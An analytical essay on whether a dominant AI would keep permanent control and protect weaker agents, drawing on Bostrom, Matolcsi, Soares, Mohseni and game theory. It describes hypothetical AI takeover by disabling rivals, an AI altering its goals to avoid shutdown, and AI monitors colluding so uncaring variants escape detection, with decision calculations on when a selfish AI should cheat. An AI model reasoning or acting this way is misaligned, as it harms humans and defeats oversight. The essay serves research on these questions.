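An invasion fleet can't expect anyone at its destination to help it stop. As the essay quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) explains, it therefore has to carry fuel for braking, and accelerating that fuel takes more energy at launch.

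Wiblin concludes that whoever settles a galaxy first will probably keep it. The conclusion assumes known physics and a defender spread across billions of moving habitats. A civilization on one planet would be an easy target, so A would be safe only after leaving Earth and dispersing.

MacAskill's argument concerns star systems, which can be much closer together than galaxies. If an attacker four light-years away launched a projectile at 90% of the speed of light, the defender would have at most about five months of warning. That might still be enough for a well-prepared defender, but Millidge's conclusion doesn't automatically apply to star systems.

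Strong defenses would protect A's rivals too. If R reached another star system before A could stop it, A might never be able to remove it. A would keep its larger share, but it couldn't dictate terms to R. One reader of Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* asked whether natural selection would return if several long-lasting AI institutions had conflicting values. Such institutions might coexist indefinitely if defenses were strong, but if defenses were weak, each would always be at risk of being displaced by the others.

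Even if nobody can seize A's territory, someone might be able to destroy it. In *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, JordanStone (2025) expects destructive technology to eventually outpace every defense. The post's main example is *vacuum decay*, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would spread at the speed of light and tear all matter apart. Nobody knows whether it is possible, but JordanStone guesses the chance is 50%.

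If such a catastrophe is possible, expansion could make A less safe. Suppose a million settled star systems each have an independent one in a billion chance per year of setting one off. The combined risk is 0.1% a year, which gives A a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years. JordanStone's proposed solution is a governing system that spreads along with the settlers, watches everything they do and can't be overthrown, which is close to the institution that Finnveden and colleagues describe. So this danger is a stronger objection to sharing space with others than to ruling all of it.

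### Freezing or adapting

A might also destroy itself. Eubanks imagines an intelligent robot whose most important rule is never to do anything fatal to itself. To survive indefinitely, it has to be able to rewrite its own program, because its designers can't anticipate every danger. But then it could also rewrite that rule. To be sure it never will, it would have to predict how it would respond to every situation, including how each change to its program might lead to others. Eubanks uses Alan Turing's work on the limits of computation to show that no method can do this for every possible program.

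Like the proofs about testing successors, this result doesn't show that a particular agent will fail. Finnveden and colleagues could also reply that the institution doesn't have to rewrite itself, because it could keep restoring its original systems.

An agent that stops learning can still run into something new. In Eubanks's model, an agent survives by acting only when its environment is safe. Suppose every odd-numbered turn has been safe so far, and the agent has learned to act on those turns. On turn 999, the pattern breaks and the agent dies. In a varied population, some agents might have happened to sit out that turn, but a single agent has to foresee the danger. A's institution runs this kind of risk if it stops learning, but its goals may drift if it continues.

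A frozen institution is safest where little changes, so Finnveden and colleagues are most confident about a stagnant civilization on Earth. But the sun will make Earth uninhabitable for complex life in one or two billion years, and an institution that halts technology too early may be unable to leave.

### Getting there in the first place

Finnveden and colleagues start with an institution that already dominates the world, so their argument doesn't show that A can reach that position. Bostrom argued that the first superintelligent system might turn its lead into permanent control by disabling competing projects. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, a student dissertation (Wu, 2022), disputes several steps in Bostrom's argument. The leader's progress may slow as discoveries get harder, which lets others catch up. Some rivals may also be working in secret, and the leader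 can't disable a project it doesn't know about.

Wu also points out that a breakthrough takes time to become power. Scientists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, but the first atomic bomb didn't explode until July 1945. During such a delay, rivals can build on the same science, and they only need enough strength to resist. Wu thinks resisting usually takes less time than dominating. But in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, even a quick defense can come too late if the defender starts far enough behind.

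Wu's objections show that permanent control isn't certain, though it may still be likely. They matter to A because A has to decide how to treat B before it knows whether it will ever dominate. Suppose A has a 20% chance of becoming dominant and, if it does, a 75% chance of staying dominant forever. Its overall chance of permanent dominance is then only 15%.

### Rivals from outside

A's institution could meet an alien civilization at least as powerful as itself. Finnveden and colleagues consider this the most likely way for an otherwise permanent order to end, but the models they cite suggest that first contact is probably billions of years away. Whether A can know that no stronger agent already exists is a separate question.

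About 150 billion years from now, the expansion of the universe should make it impossible to travel beyond a few dozen nearby galaxies. If A's institution controlled all of those galaxies by then, no outside rival could ever reach it.

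## Can an agent know that no stronger agent exists?

Suppose an AI agent, A, has disabled every rival on Earth and sees no sign of anyone else in the sky. A is more capable than every other agent it knows about, but a stronger one might exist where A can't see it. The more likely A would have been to notice a stronger agent, the more its failure to find one suggests that none exists.

Suppose A starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a stronger agent exists. If A would have noticed such an agent nine times out of ten, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 9%. If A would have noticed it only one time in ten, the chance is still about 47%. Better telescopes can help A rule out agents that visibly change the sky, but not agents that hide, that are too far away for their light to have reached A, or that are running A's world as a computer simulation.

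### The cosmic host

Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, argues that much more powerful agents probably exist. The *cosmic host* is Bostrom's name for whatever entity or group of entities has the most influence over reality as a whole. It has several possible members:

| Candidate | Why it might exist | How it could learn what A did |
|---|---|---|
| Distant civilizations | The universe may be infinite, or at least large enough to contain many | By meeting A or finding traces of its actions |
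| Simulators | Advanced civilizations may simulate many worlds like ours | By looking at the simulation |
| Agents in other universes or quantum branches | Some theories in physics imply that these exist | Only by predicting A |
| A deity | Some religions teach that one exists | By supernatural means |

Bostrom also includes superintelligent systems that humans may build later, so A might become a member. The case doesn't depend on finding aliens nearby. Bostrom thinks it is far from certain, and arguably not even likely, that the observable universe contains another civilization.

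An agent in another universe can't attack A, but it might still affect something A cares about. If A wants as many paperclips as possible to exist in any universe, the other agent could make some in its own universe if it predicts that A will do something for it in return. If A only wants to keep control of its own data center, the other agent can't offer it anything.

Bostrom suggests several ways such different agents might come to share rules. Advanced societies that take advice from AI and can redesign themselves might end up with similar values. Agents with different goals might agree on rules when they meet, as countries do, or predict each other's choices and act accordingly. Even two agents at war might both want a third party strong enough to make them stop.

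If such rules exist, a newcomer that breaks them may suffer for it. Bostrom therefore thinks a new superintelligence would have both a moral and a practical reason to respect them, and that even an agent with no moral motives should respond to the practical one.

A can't tell from that how to treat B. Bostrom lists many ways the host might weigh its members' interests, including one vote per person, one vote per civilization, and more votes for the more powerful. If the more powerful get more votes, the rules might protect A from stronger agents but give B almost no protection from A.

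### Would such agents care what A does?

According to a 2026 critique, Bostrom's argument assumes too much about advanced agents. They would have to be rational in a way we would recognize, be able to coordinate over huge distances, and care about events far away. A would then need a reason to follow their preferences and a way to discover them. If each of these five steps had a 70% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five were true would be only about 17%.

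The critique describes several kinds of advanced civilization that would leave A alone. Some might hide because contact is dangerous, or shut down for billions of years until the universe is colder and computing is more efficient. Others might think it wrong to interfere, or have no interest in anyone else.

One reply is that A could still be in danger even if most civilizations don't expand, because a single expansionist group could reach it. But a group that expands to gain territory may not care how A treated B. The critique weakens the case that stronger agents enforce shared rules more than the case that they exist.

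Current AI models don't all adopt Bostrom's way of thinking when told to. *Cosmic Host Moral Parliament* tested models on 30 moral scenarios, using sets of principles that gave the supposed norms of the cosmic host between 0% and 90% of the weight. In early results, Gemini 3 Pro shifted the most toward the host's norms, while Claude Opus 4.5 still strongly favored human welfare and GPT-5.1 generally favored reducing suffering. These models are far less capable than the agents Bostrom has in mind, so the results provide little evidence of what a superintelligence would conclude.

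### The Demiurge's Older Brother

The blogger Scott Alexander's short story *The Demiurge's Older Brother* (2017) offers a reason why agents might agree on a rule before they meet. A newly built superintelligence called 9-tsiak wakes up and reasons as follows:

1. The universe is 12.8 billion years old, so other superintelligences have almost certainly come before it.
2. An older one would have more resources and would win any fight, so 9-tsiak can expect to be destroyed.
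3. It can't talk to the older one yet, but it can simulate it and work out what terms it would accept.
4. The simulated agent, Older Brother, says that it was afraid too. When it woke up, it had no way to know that it was the first.
5. Both would therefore have accepted the same rule at the start: whichever turns out to be stronger will protect the weaker one's values, as long as this isn't too costly.

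Older Brother also wants 9-tsiak to spare any living civilization that might one day build a superintelligence. It says it will destroy any superintelligence that hasn't promised this. 9-tsiak agrees, and also promises to hide its work from such civilizations. In the story, this is why humans have never seen aliens. If something like this were true, A could learn very little about its rank from an empty sky.

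An agreement of this kind is called *acausal trade*, because the two sides never communicate. *The Hour I First Believed* (2018) explains that each side can simulate the other and see that it will keep the deal. This resembles the superrational cooperation between copies, but the two agents need accurate models of each other instead of identical minds.

Accurate models may be hard to get. A couldn't predict exactly what a more capable successor would do, and 9-tsiak has the same difficulty with Older Brother. The story partly avoids this because Older Brother made its promise just after waking, when it was presumably no more capable than 9-tsiak. But Older Brother still has to keep the promise after discovering that it is the strongest, when it no longer needs protection. A and R faced the same commitment problem.

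### Who gains from the rule?

Older Brother illustrates the argument with two civilizations a thousand light-years apart, at about the same stage of development. When one builds a superintelligence, the other may have built its own at any time in the last thousand years, and the news would not have arrived yet. In this example, each superintelligence has a 50% chance of being the stronger one, and the winner takes everything.

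If they instead follow a rule that lets the weaker one keep a tenth of the universe, each has an even chance of getting 90% or 10%, which still averages 50%. An agent that values every additional star equally therefore gains nothing from the rule. One reader of the story noted that such an agent would even prefer a 50.001% chance of the whole universe to a guaranteed half.

The rule does help agents that care less about each additional star. If an agent's satisfaction grows with the square root of its share, gambling on everything is worth 0.5 and following the rule is worth about 0.63. Bostrom thinks human values are like this, since most of us would rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of a hundred.

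Agents can also gain if their goals are compatible. In the story's *values handshake*, both agents adopt an average of their goals. Suppose one wants to cure diseases and the other wants to build telescopes. If each got 70% of what it wanted by sharing the universe, both would do better than with a 50% chance of getting everything.

Another reader doubted that a slightly older superintelligence would have an overwhelming advantage. After a rapid start, its growth might depend mainly on how quickly it could reach new stars. If two superintelligences a thousand light-years apart expand at nearly the speed of light and one starts a year earlier, the older one will have claimed only about 0.6% more space when they meet. They would therefore bargain almost as equals.

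A third reader suggested a selfish alternative to the rule, in which a superintelligence could make peace with any others it met and conquer every civilization that hadn't built one yet. Those civilizations couldn't retaliate, and conquering them would prevent new competitors from appearing. The reader compared this to companies colluding to control a market. So even if superintelligences agreed on a rule, it would protect B only if the stronger ones required A to follow it when dealing with agents as weak as B.

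### Changing goals to earn trust

A could try to make its promises believable by changing what it wants. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) begins with a story about an AI that cares only about paperclips. When it reaches human-level intelligence, it realizes that its programmers will probably switch it off. A promise to care about them wouldn't be credible, so it rewrites its goals to give equal weight to paperclips and what its programmers want. It expects to make more paperclips this way than if they switched it off.

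The AI later divides its concern equally among paperclips, its programmers and humanity, and makes its code easier for people to check. By the time it is strong enough to turn everyone into paperclips, it no longer wants to. It then expands into space and meets thousands of equally powerful agents. Competition forces them all to give up more and more of their original goals to influence one another, until the AI hardly cares about paperclips.

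According to Miller and colleagues, an agent will usually change its goals only if the change serves its old goals, it cares how other agents treat it, and those agents can see at least part of what it wants. An agent far stronger than everyone around it has no reason to change. An agent's belief about whether it has unseen equals could therefore affect which goals it ends up with.

For example, suppose A keeps its present goals. It will achieve 100 units of what it wants if it never meets an equal, but only 10 if it does, because they will fight. If it changes its goals to include some concern for others, it will achieve 90 units if it never meets an equal and 50 if it does. By its present goals, A should change if it thinks the chance of meeting an equal is above 20%.

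But A might do better to wait and change only when it meets another agent. Changing early makes sense if a later change would come too late or look insincere. Miller and colleagues suggest that an AI in control of the solar system might consider what its treatment of life on Earth would signal to agents it met later.

Other agents would have reason to distrust even an early change, because A might have hidden a program to restore its old goals once it was safe. In the story, the AI spends much effort checking whether its past self did this.

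A series of goal changes could also defeat their original purpose. Suppose a paperclip maximizer and a thumbtack maximizer each agree to value both things equally. They then meet a third agent that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips and threatens war unless they adopt its goals. They agree because, under their new goals, the extra thumbtacks gained by avoiding war outweigh the loss of every paperclip. The paperclip maximizer could have prevented this by accepting only changes that served its original goal, but then the thumbtack maximizer would have trusted it less.

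### What if A is in a simulation?

A simulator could watch what A does more easily than any other kind of stronger agent. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) proposes a way for humans to use the possibility that an AI is in a simulation. If humanity learns to build AI that shares its values and settles much of the universe, it could simulate many societies like ours in which a hostile AI takes over. Humanity would then give ten real planets to each simulated AI that let the simulated humans live freely on Earth for at least a billion years, while an AI that didn't would get, at best, a computer to run on.

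An AI that had just taken over our world wouldn't know whether it was in one of these simulations. Suppose that out of every 100 civilizations, 50 lose control of their AI and the other 50 each run two simulations. There would then be 50 real AIs in this position and 100 simulated ones, so the AI should think there is about a two in three chance that it is simulated.

An AI that only wants resources loses one planet by sparing humans if its world is real, and gains ten if its world is a simulation of this kind. It should therefore spare them if it thinks the chance of being in such a simulation is above one in eleven, or about 9%. An AI that mainly wanted to survive would have even more reason to cooperate.

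The plan may stop working once the AI is capable enough to find out whether its world is real. Matolcsi would therefore reward only AIs that first changed their own code so that neither they nor their successors would ever harm humans. The humans on Earth would then still be safe even if the AI went on to conquer the rest of the universe and learned that it had never been in a simulation.

### Soares's reply

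Matolcsi was answering Nate Soares, who argues that clever reasoning about simulations or distant trading partners won't make a hostile AI spare humans. In Soares's view, such an AI cooperates only when doing so gets it more of what it wants. If humans would have built the AI whether or not it was going to keep its promises, it gains nothing from them by doing so. Somebody else would have to offer it more for sparing humans than it would gain by using their planet.

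Soares sees no particular reason to think simulators would reward this. They might just as well reward an AI for pursuing its own goals well, or for making something else they like. Matolcsi replies that anyone who simulates Earth at the moment humans build advanced AI is quite likely to be descended from humans, or from an AI that humans built.

Soares and Matolcsi also disagree about how often humanity survives. Soares says that if survival depended on 75 even-odds quantum events all going our way, a chance of about one in 4 × 10^22, survivors could barely obtain one star for everyone else, even by trading away everything they had. Matolcsi thinks humanity's chances are far better. The AI might also consider how things could have gone from 200 years ago, when the outcome may have been less settled.

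Soares also suspects that the survivors would rather spend their resources on themselves. Matolcsi answers that only a few of them need to contribute, and promises to do so if given the chance.

Both accept that an agent has to get more from a concession than it gives up. Matolcsi asks for one planet because the survivors couldn't offer enough in return for half of the universe. If Matolcsi is right, A might have reason to make small concessions, but not to share its power equally.

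### What can a small probability support?

For a hidden agent to give A a reason to treat B well, it has to exist, find out how A behaved, and care enough to reward or punish it. Suppose the chance that it exists is 50%, the chance that it would then find out is 20%, and the chance that it would then take everything from A for cheating B is 10%. A's chance of losing everything because it cheated is

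0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 1%

If A values all resources equally, it should give up at most 1% of what it has to avoid this. That isn't enough to make A keep its agreement to leave B a tenth of its computing capacity, but it would be if B needed only half a percent.

The hidden agent might also want the opposite. Suppose there is an 8% chance that it would take everything from A for wasting resources on B. The two possibilities then mostly cancel out, and A should give up only about 0.2%. If A has no idea which is more likely, they cancel out completely, and the possibility of a stronger agent gives A no reason to treat B well or badly. Alexander's story and Matolcsi's proposal give A some reason to expect a stronger agent to favor kindness.

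If A expects to control a great deal, even a tiny chance of losing it can justify a small concession. Suppose A expects to control 100 billion star systems, and sees a one in a trillion chance of losing them all if it destroys humanity. Its expected loss is a tenth of a star system, which is much more than the Earth. But the Earth may be worth more to A while it controls little else, especially if sparing humans slows it down when rivals are close behind.

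An agent that responds to such small chances is also easy to exploit. In *Pascal's mugging*, someone threatens an agent with an enormous loss, and the agent pays even though the threat is almost certainly empty. Miller and colleagues suggest that an AI might change its goals so that these threats no longer work. If A did this by ignoring very unlikely losses, it might also ignore the chance that a stronger agent exists.

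Even if A does worry, it may try to satisfy a stronger agent while giving up as little as possible. Soares suggests that an AI might kill everyone but keep scans of their brains, in case aliens later wanted to buy them. A stronger agent could discourage this by offering a larger reward for better treatment. Matolcsi suggests giving an AI two planets for running the scanned minds in a virtual world, and ten for leaving people alive and free.

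## Does the chance of being overtaken give a reason to treat weaker agents well?

Suppose an AI agent, A, has agreed to leave B, a weaker agent, a tenth of its computing capacity. A might keep the agreement because a stronger agent it can't see could punish it for cheating, but that danger is hard to estimate. The chance that an ordinary successor will overtake A may be a better reason, since recent AI models have usually lost first place within months. How much the prospect of losing its lead matters depends on how A would treat B if A were sure to stay ahead.

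### Leverage or care

In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, Aydin Mohseni models a bargain between humanity and a far more capable AI over a fixed stock of resources. The model applies equally well to A and B. Mohseni's test is whether the weaker party ends up at least as well off as it was before the stronger one arrived.

Bargaining guarantees each party only its *disagreement point*, which is what that party gets if bargaining fails. If A can seize B's chips when talks break down, B may accept a deal that leaves it worse off than if A had never existed.

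B can do better if it has *leverage*, meaning something it can withhold from A or a cost it can impose on A. Let θ be the fraction of its output that A could produce without B's help. If A doesn't care about B, a deal can leave both of them better off than they would be without each other only if

θ < 1 − max(m, x)

where m is the share of resources B needs to keep working, and x is the share it needs to be as well off as before. B's help adds 1 − θ to A's output, so A won't give up more than that share in return. Suppose m is 0.05 and x is 0.1. If A can do 80% of the work alone, B's help is worth 20% and A can afford to leave it a tenth. If A can do 95% alone, B's help is worth only 5%, and A will keep the tenth.

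This condition doesn't depend on A's capability. If A becomes a thousand times more productive but still needs B for a fifth of its output, B's help is still worth a fifth of what A produces. B is at risk when A stops needing its help, however capable A is.

Even when a good deal is possible, B may not get it. If A has most of the bargaining power and B's disagreement point is low, A can give B only the 5% that keeps it working. Mohseni tried 16,384 combinations of the model's parameter values. The condition held for 62% of them, but an AI that didn't care about humans left them better off than before in only 37%. These figures depend on the ranges Mohseni chose, so they aren't probabilities.

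If several AIs want B's help, competition among them may raise B's share, but never above 1 − θ. If A can get the same help from several agents like B, those agents will undercut each other until each gets only its disagreement point.

Suppose A no longer needs B at all, so θ is 1. B can then keep its tenth only if it could destroy more than a tenth of A's output in a conflict. This gets harder as A grows. Destroying 2 units is enough when A produces 10, but not when it produces 1,000.

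Once B has no leverage, everything depends on whether A cares about it. Let α be the weight A gives to B's welfare, with the remaining 1 − α going to A's own goal. Let κ be how much A can achieve toward that goal with all the resources, and b be B's welfare before A existed. Leaving B a share x costs A κx and gives B back its old welfare of b. For A to be willing, αb must be at least (1 − α)κx, which means that

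α ≥ κx / (κx + b)

With x at 0.1 and b at 0.632, the value Mohseni uses in calculations, the required weight rises quickly:

| A's capability (κ) | Minimum weight on B's welfare (α) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 |

The exact numbers depend on the units used to measure welfare and output. The upward trend depends on A's use for extra resources continuing to grow relative to B's, which Mohseni calls the premise of insatiable goals. If A wanted only one data center, it would need to care only a little about B to leave B a tenth of everything else.

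Technology might also reduce the resources needed to satisfy B. If x fell from 0.1 to 0.001 while κ rose from 10 to 1,000, the required weight would stay at 0.61. But this has a limit when B is humanity, because people need some land, food and energy however advanced the technology is. People may also want to correct an AI's mistakes. In an extension of the model, even an AI with limited goals has to care about humans somewhat before it will accept correction, and the better correction works, the more it has to care.

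A might have no reason to attack B, but it could still hurt B by competing for the same resources. As a group becomes less important, it gets easier to harm but also less worth harming, and few people today see hunter-gatherers as a threat to their plans. Mohseni agrees that B loses nothing if A can get what it wants without touching anything of B's. But if both of them buy electricity, A can outbid B. People weren't hostile to horses and mules in the United States, yet most of the population disappeared after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them.

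### Does care survive competition?

Suppose A does care about B, but A is one of many AI variants that developers copy, modify and retire. A variant that leaves B a tenth of its resources has less to grow with than one that leaves B nothing. In Mohseni's model, uncaring variants spread if

chance of detection × share of resources lost when caught < share that caring variants give away

Suppose monitors confiscate half the resources of any uncaring variant they catch. If they catch 15% of uncaring variants, the expected penalty is 7.5% of a variant's resources, which is less than the 10% that caring variants give away, so uncaring variants take over. If the monitors catch 25%, the expected penalty rises to 12.5% and the uncaring variants die out.

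The result is less stable if the monitors are AIs from the same population. Suppose monitors would catch half of the uncaring variants if all monitors were honest, but uncaring monitors catch none. Once more than 60% of the population is uncaring, the detection rate falls below 20%, the expected penalty falls below 10%, and the uncaring variants replace the rest of the population.

One generous agent can't make up for this. If several AIs care about B, each would rather let another give, and an AI gives something only if every AI that cares more about B has already given all it has. The most generous agents therefore grow the slowest and have less and less to give.

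### Would a dominant agent take everything?

Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, is more hopeful. Thompson imagines an AI that cares nothing for humans and wants their zinc to make paperclips. If humans can punish theft, and would lose less by punishing it than by tolerating it, the AI will buy the zinc instead. If the AI is too strong to punish but has rivals, humans can move their production to a rival's territory, so the AI will leave them some of the zinc to keep them from moving.

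Even if humans can do neither, a patient AI may prefer to tax them. Thompson borrows this idea from the economist Mancur Olson's work on autocrats, who do better over time if their subjects stay productive. Suppose that taking everything gives the AI 10 units of zinc this year but only 1 a year afterward, because people have no reason to produce more. Taxing them gives it 2 units every year. Let δ be what a unit next year is worth to the AI compared with one today. Taxing is better if

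δ × (10 − 1) ≥ 10 − 2

so δ must be at least 8/9, or about 0.89. If δ is 0.95, taxing is worth 40 units in total and taking everything is worth 29.

Thompson also considers an AI that has only one opportunity to take anything. Humans could then produce just enough for themselves until the AI paid for more in advance, since it can't steal zinc that nobody has mined yet. Thompson models this argument on an account of banditry in precolonial west central Africa, and concludes that the worst outcome for humans occurs only if they can't punish the AI, they can't leave, and the AI is impatient.

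Thompson and Mohseni disagree partly because they use different standards. Thompson asks whether the AI would take everything, while Mohseni asks whether humans would be as well off as before. A population that pays a fifth of its output in tribute and gets nothing back has not lost everything, but it is worse off than before.

They also make different assumptions about whether the AI needs people. Thompson expects the AI to find human labor useful even if it is better than humans at everything, because its own computing power would be more valuable on harder problems. But A may want only the mines. If A could seize them and run them with robots that produced 3 units a year, it would get 10 units now and 3 a year afterward, which is better than taxing people for 2 units a year, however patient A is.

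Thompson thinks a self-sufficient AI would have little reason to steal, though it might still pollute. Humans could pay it to pollute less, but only if they had something it wanted.

### Would AIs protect agents they have overtaken?

A secure lead therefore gives A no reason to protect a B that it neither needs nor fears, but an insecure lead might. People have norms against mistreating the elderly, partly because they expect to be old themselves. The most capable AI today may be outdated in a few years, so AIs might adopt a similar norm against harming less capable agents, which could also protect humans.

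Humans would be easier to include in such a norm than wild animals are in ours. People often harm animals by accident, because sparing them is expensive and animals can't negotiate. Even if humans produced almost nothing of value to AIs, they could still talk, plan and make agreements, and they might be able to enhance their own abilities.

A skeptic can reply that human norms work because nearly everyone cares about them. Most people feel the norms are right and will punish those who break them, even at some loss to themselves. That keeps the few who don't care in check. If hardly any AIs cared about norms, the only norms that would matter are those backed by force, and the enforcers would break them too whenever they stood to gain. A powerful enough group of AIs could also replace one rule with another that suited all of its members better.

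One answer is that AIs that have to cooperate with one another may find rules like contracts and property rights useful for the same reasons human societies did. People weren't born respecting these institutions. Societies adopted them because they worked, and people came to care about them later. But this gives AIs a reason to make rules only with agents whose cooperation they need.

The comparison with old age also has a weakness. People who protect the elderly are protecting a group they expect to join. An AI that worries about becoming outdated could likewise support a rule that protects outdated AIs but not humans, or one that protects former leaders but not B, which has never led.

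Legal protection has a similar problem. Mohseni argues that if humans have no leverage left, the law can be enforced only by another AI, whose own care for humans then matters, or by a constraint built into the first AI, which is a form of alignment.

### When does restraint pay?

We can work out when a selfish A should keep its agreement. Suppose A gains g by cheating B now, and another agent later overtakes A with probability p. Let L be what A would lose if the new leader treated it badly instead of well. As before, δ is how much A values the future compared with the present.

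A also needs to know how much its treatment of B would affect its own treatment later. Call this q. If a new leader would treat A badly 60% of the time when A had kept its word, and 80% of the time when it had cheated, q is 0.2. Keeping the agreement pays if

δpqL > g

Suppose δ is 0.9, p is 0.5, L is 100 and g is 5.

| Effect of A's conduct on its later treatment (q) | Expected loss from cheating (δpqL) | Gain from cheating (g) | Best choice |
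|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 9 | 5 | Keep the agreement |
| 0.02 | 0.9 | 5 | Cheat |

The 60% risk of bad treatment doesn't appear in the test because A faces it either way. For the same reason, the chance of being overtaken isn't enough by itself to make A behave well. If q is 0.02, A's expected loss from cheating is only 1.8, even if another agent is certain to overtake it. With p at 0.5, A should keep the agreement only if q is above about 11%.

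The effect is probably largest if B itself might take the lead, because B will know what A did and have a reason to resent it. This gives A a reason to be kind only to agents that might overtake it, so an AI that thought this way might ignore the rest.

Keeping the agreement could also make A more likely to lose its lead, since A gives up computing power it could have used for research. Suppose this raises the chance of losing the lead from 50% to 60%. If A keeps its word, its expected loss from bad treatment, using the figures above, is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 100, or 32.4. If it cheats, the expected loss is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 100, or 36, but it gains 5, for a net loss of 31. A should then cheat, even though q is still 0.2.

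### A chain of leaders

A new leader might care how A had treated others if it expected to lose the lead too and thought its own successor would judge it by whether it had punished A.

Economists study this kind of reasoning with *overlapping-generations games*, in which players come and go while the group continues. *Cooperation in Ongoing Organizations* (Cremer, 1986) showed that people cooperate more in an organization that lasts forever than a one-time model would predict, even though each member belongs to it for only a limited time.

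Offerman, Potters and Verbon (1998), in *Cooperation in An Overlapping Generations Experiment*, use a simple example called the Pension Game. Players take turns in a line, and each one chooses whether to support the player before. If we think of the players as successive leaders, each new leader decides whether to leave the old one a share of its resources. A leader's payoff depends on its own choice and its successor's:

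| | Successor supports it | Successor refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Leader supports its predecessor | 50 | 15 |
| Leader refuses | 70 | 30 |

If the successor's choice doesn't depend on what the leader does, a leader always gets more by refusing. But if every leader follows the rule of supporting its predecessor only if all earlier leaders did the same, a leader that supports its predecessor gets 50 and one that refuses gets 30. Each leader follows the rule for selfish reasons, and q is 1 because a leader's conduct completely determines how its successor treats it.

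This works only if nobody knows which leader will be last. A leader that knows it will have no successor gains nothing by supporting its predecessor, so it refuses. The leader before it expects this and refuses too, and so on back to the first leader. Messner and Polborn (2003) point out in *Cooperation in Stochastic OLG games* that Cremer's result therefore requires an institution that lasts forever.

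An agent that makes its dominance permanent is a last leader of this kind. Suppose a permanent leader always refuses to support its predecessor, and each leader thinks its successor might be permanent. A leader that supports its predecessor gets 50 if its successor is temporary and 15 if it is permanent. A leader that refuses gets 30 either way. Supporting is better if the chance of a permanent successor is below four in seven, or about 57%.

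A moderate chance of permanent dominance therefore doesn't stop leaders from following the rule. But if everyone expects that chance to rise above 57% by the tenth leader, the tenth will refuse to follow the rule. The ninth will expect this and refuse as well, and so will every earlier leader, back to the first.

### Agents that share power for a while

The Pension Game has only one leader at a time. In *Working and Shirking*, Dickson and Shepsle study a group with several generations active at once, whose members choose each period whether to work for the common good. For AI agents, that work might be enforcing a rule that protects agents past their peak.

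Suppose each agent is active for three periods, and the group always has one agent in its first period, one in its second and one in its third. Working lowers an agent's payoff by 1.5 and raises the payoff of each of the three agents by 1. The rule is that agents work for their first two periods and then stop. If anyone breaks this rule, nobody works again.

Two agents work in each period, so an agent that follows the rule gets 0.5 in its first period, 0.5 in its second and 2 in its third. If it stopped working in its second period, it would get 1 in that period and nothing in the third. It gets 2.5 over those two periods if it continues, so it keeps working.

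Each of the three agents would get 4.5 in total instead of 3 if they all also worked in their third period. But an agent in its last period has no future reward to lose, so it won't work. The whole arrangement doesn't collapse, because the younger agents still have something to lose.

The threat that everyone will stop working is effective only against an agent that needs the others. If A can protect itself and produce everything it wants alone, it may not care. Dickson and Shepsle doubt that a group would really give up all cooperation after one offense, and think a threat to punish or expel the offender would be more believable. A group might be able to do that to an ordinary member, but not to one stronger than the rest combined.

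*Repeated Games Played by Overlapping Generations of Players* (Kandori, 1992) shows that players can sustain almost any outcome that benefits all of them if they live and overlap for long enough. AI models usually lead for only weeks or months, but fast agents could deal with each other many thousands of times in a week, and the number of interactions while they overlap is probably what matters.

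A more serious problem is that A's developer may switch A off once a better model is available, in which case a promise of good treatment afterward is worth nothing to A. Anthropic or OpenAI could make such a promise more valuable by keeping old models running, but A would still have to want what it was promised.

### Who keeps the record?

Players in these games need to know a good deal about the past. Suppose a leader refuses to support a predecessor that cheated. The leader's successor has to recognize this as a punishment, because if it sees only the latest choice, it will treat the leader as another cheater. The leader would then do better to support the cheater, and no player would have a reason to enforce the rule. Copying the last player's choice fails for this reason.

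In *Informational Constraints and the Overlapping Generations Model*, Bhaskar (1998) studies transfers between generations and finds that even mild limits on what players know about the past rule out cooperation if players choose their actions without randomizing. Randomizing can restore cooperation, but the cooperation is fragile. In *An Anti-folk Theorem in Overlapping Generations Games with Limited Observability*, Yoon (2001) reaches a similar conclusion for some games in which new players see only recent events.

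Players could instead learn about the past from those who were there. *Organizations and Overlapping Generations Games* (Lagunoff and Matsui, 2001) describes a model in which each new player relies on messages from the player it replaces. If sending a message leaves the sender worse off, general cooperation is possible only when players care at least a little about their successors, since otherwise they have no reason to send one. Some punishments in this model happen long after both the victim and the offender have left.

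AI agents could keep much better records than people do. They could log every agreement, sign the logs so others could detect changes, and store copies in many places. But while A leads, it may control many of those places, and it could delete evidence, forge records or prevent B from keeping any. A new leader that knew this might ignore A's clean record, which would make q small even if A had behaved perfectly.

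### What happens when people play these games?

A rule that would work if everyone followed it may still fail in practice. Offerman and colleagues had 77 people play the Pension Game for real money, with a 90% chance after each choice that the line would continue. Without advice, players supported their predecessors only 16% of the time. The experimenters then advised a second group to support the previous player if everyone before had done so, and explained why this was in each player's interest. Players in this group gave support 37% of the time.

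The players also wrote down what they would do in every situation they might face. In the group without advice, 72% planned to refuse no matter what anyone else had done, compared with 42% in the group with advice.

Advice could even reduce support. When the experimenters used a computer to combine the advised players' strategies in random orders, support began at 37% but soon fell to 7%. Without advice, it stayed at about 18%. Once one player refused, everyone who followed the recommended rule had to refuse as well. When the experimenters replaced that rule with one that distinguished punishment from cheating, support averaged 23%, but players who always refused still did about as well with less risk.

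Later evidence is also discouraging. *An experiment on cooperation in ongoing organizations* (2018) compared two-member organizations whose members were replaced one at a time with those whose members were both replaced at once. Newcomers who joined a remaining member paid attention to the organization's history, but the results gave at best weak support to the idea that overlapping membership increases cooperation.

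Advanced AIs might understand the game better than these players did, but a leader would still have less reason to follow the rule if its successor might be one of the 42% who always refuse. Supporting its predecessor would give it 0.58 × 50 + 0.42 × 15, or about 35 on average, compared with 30 for refusing. If more than 57% always refused, the leader would do better by refusing too.

### Rules made before anyone knows who will lead

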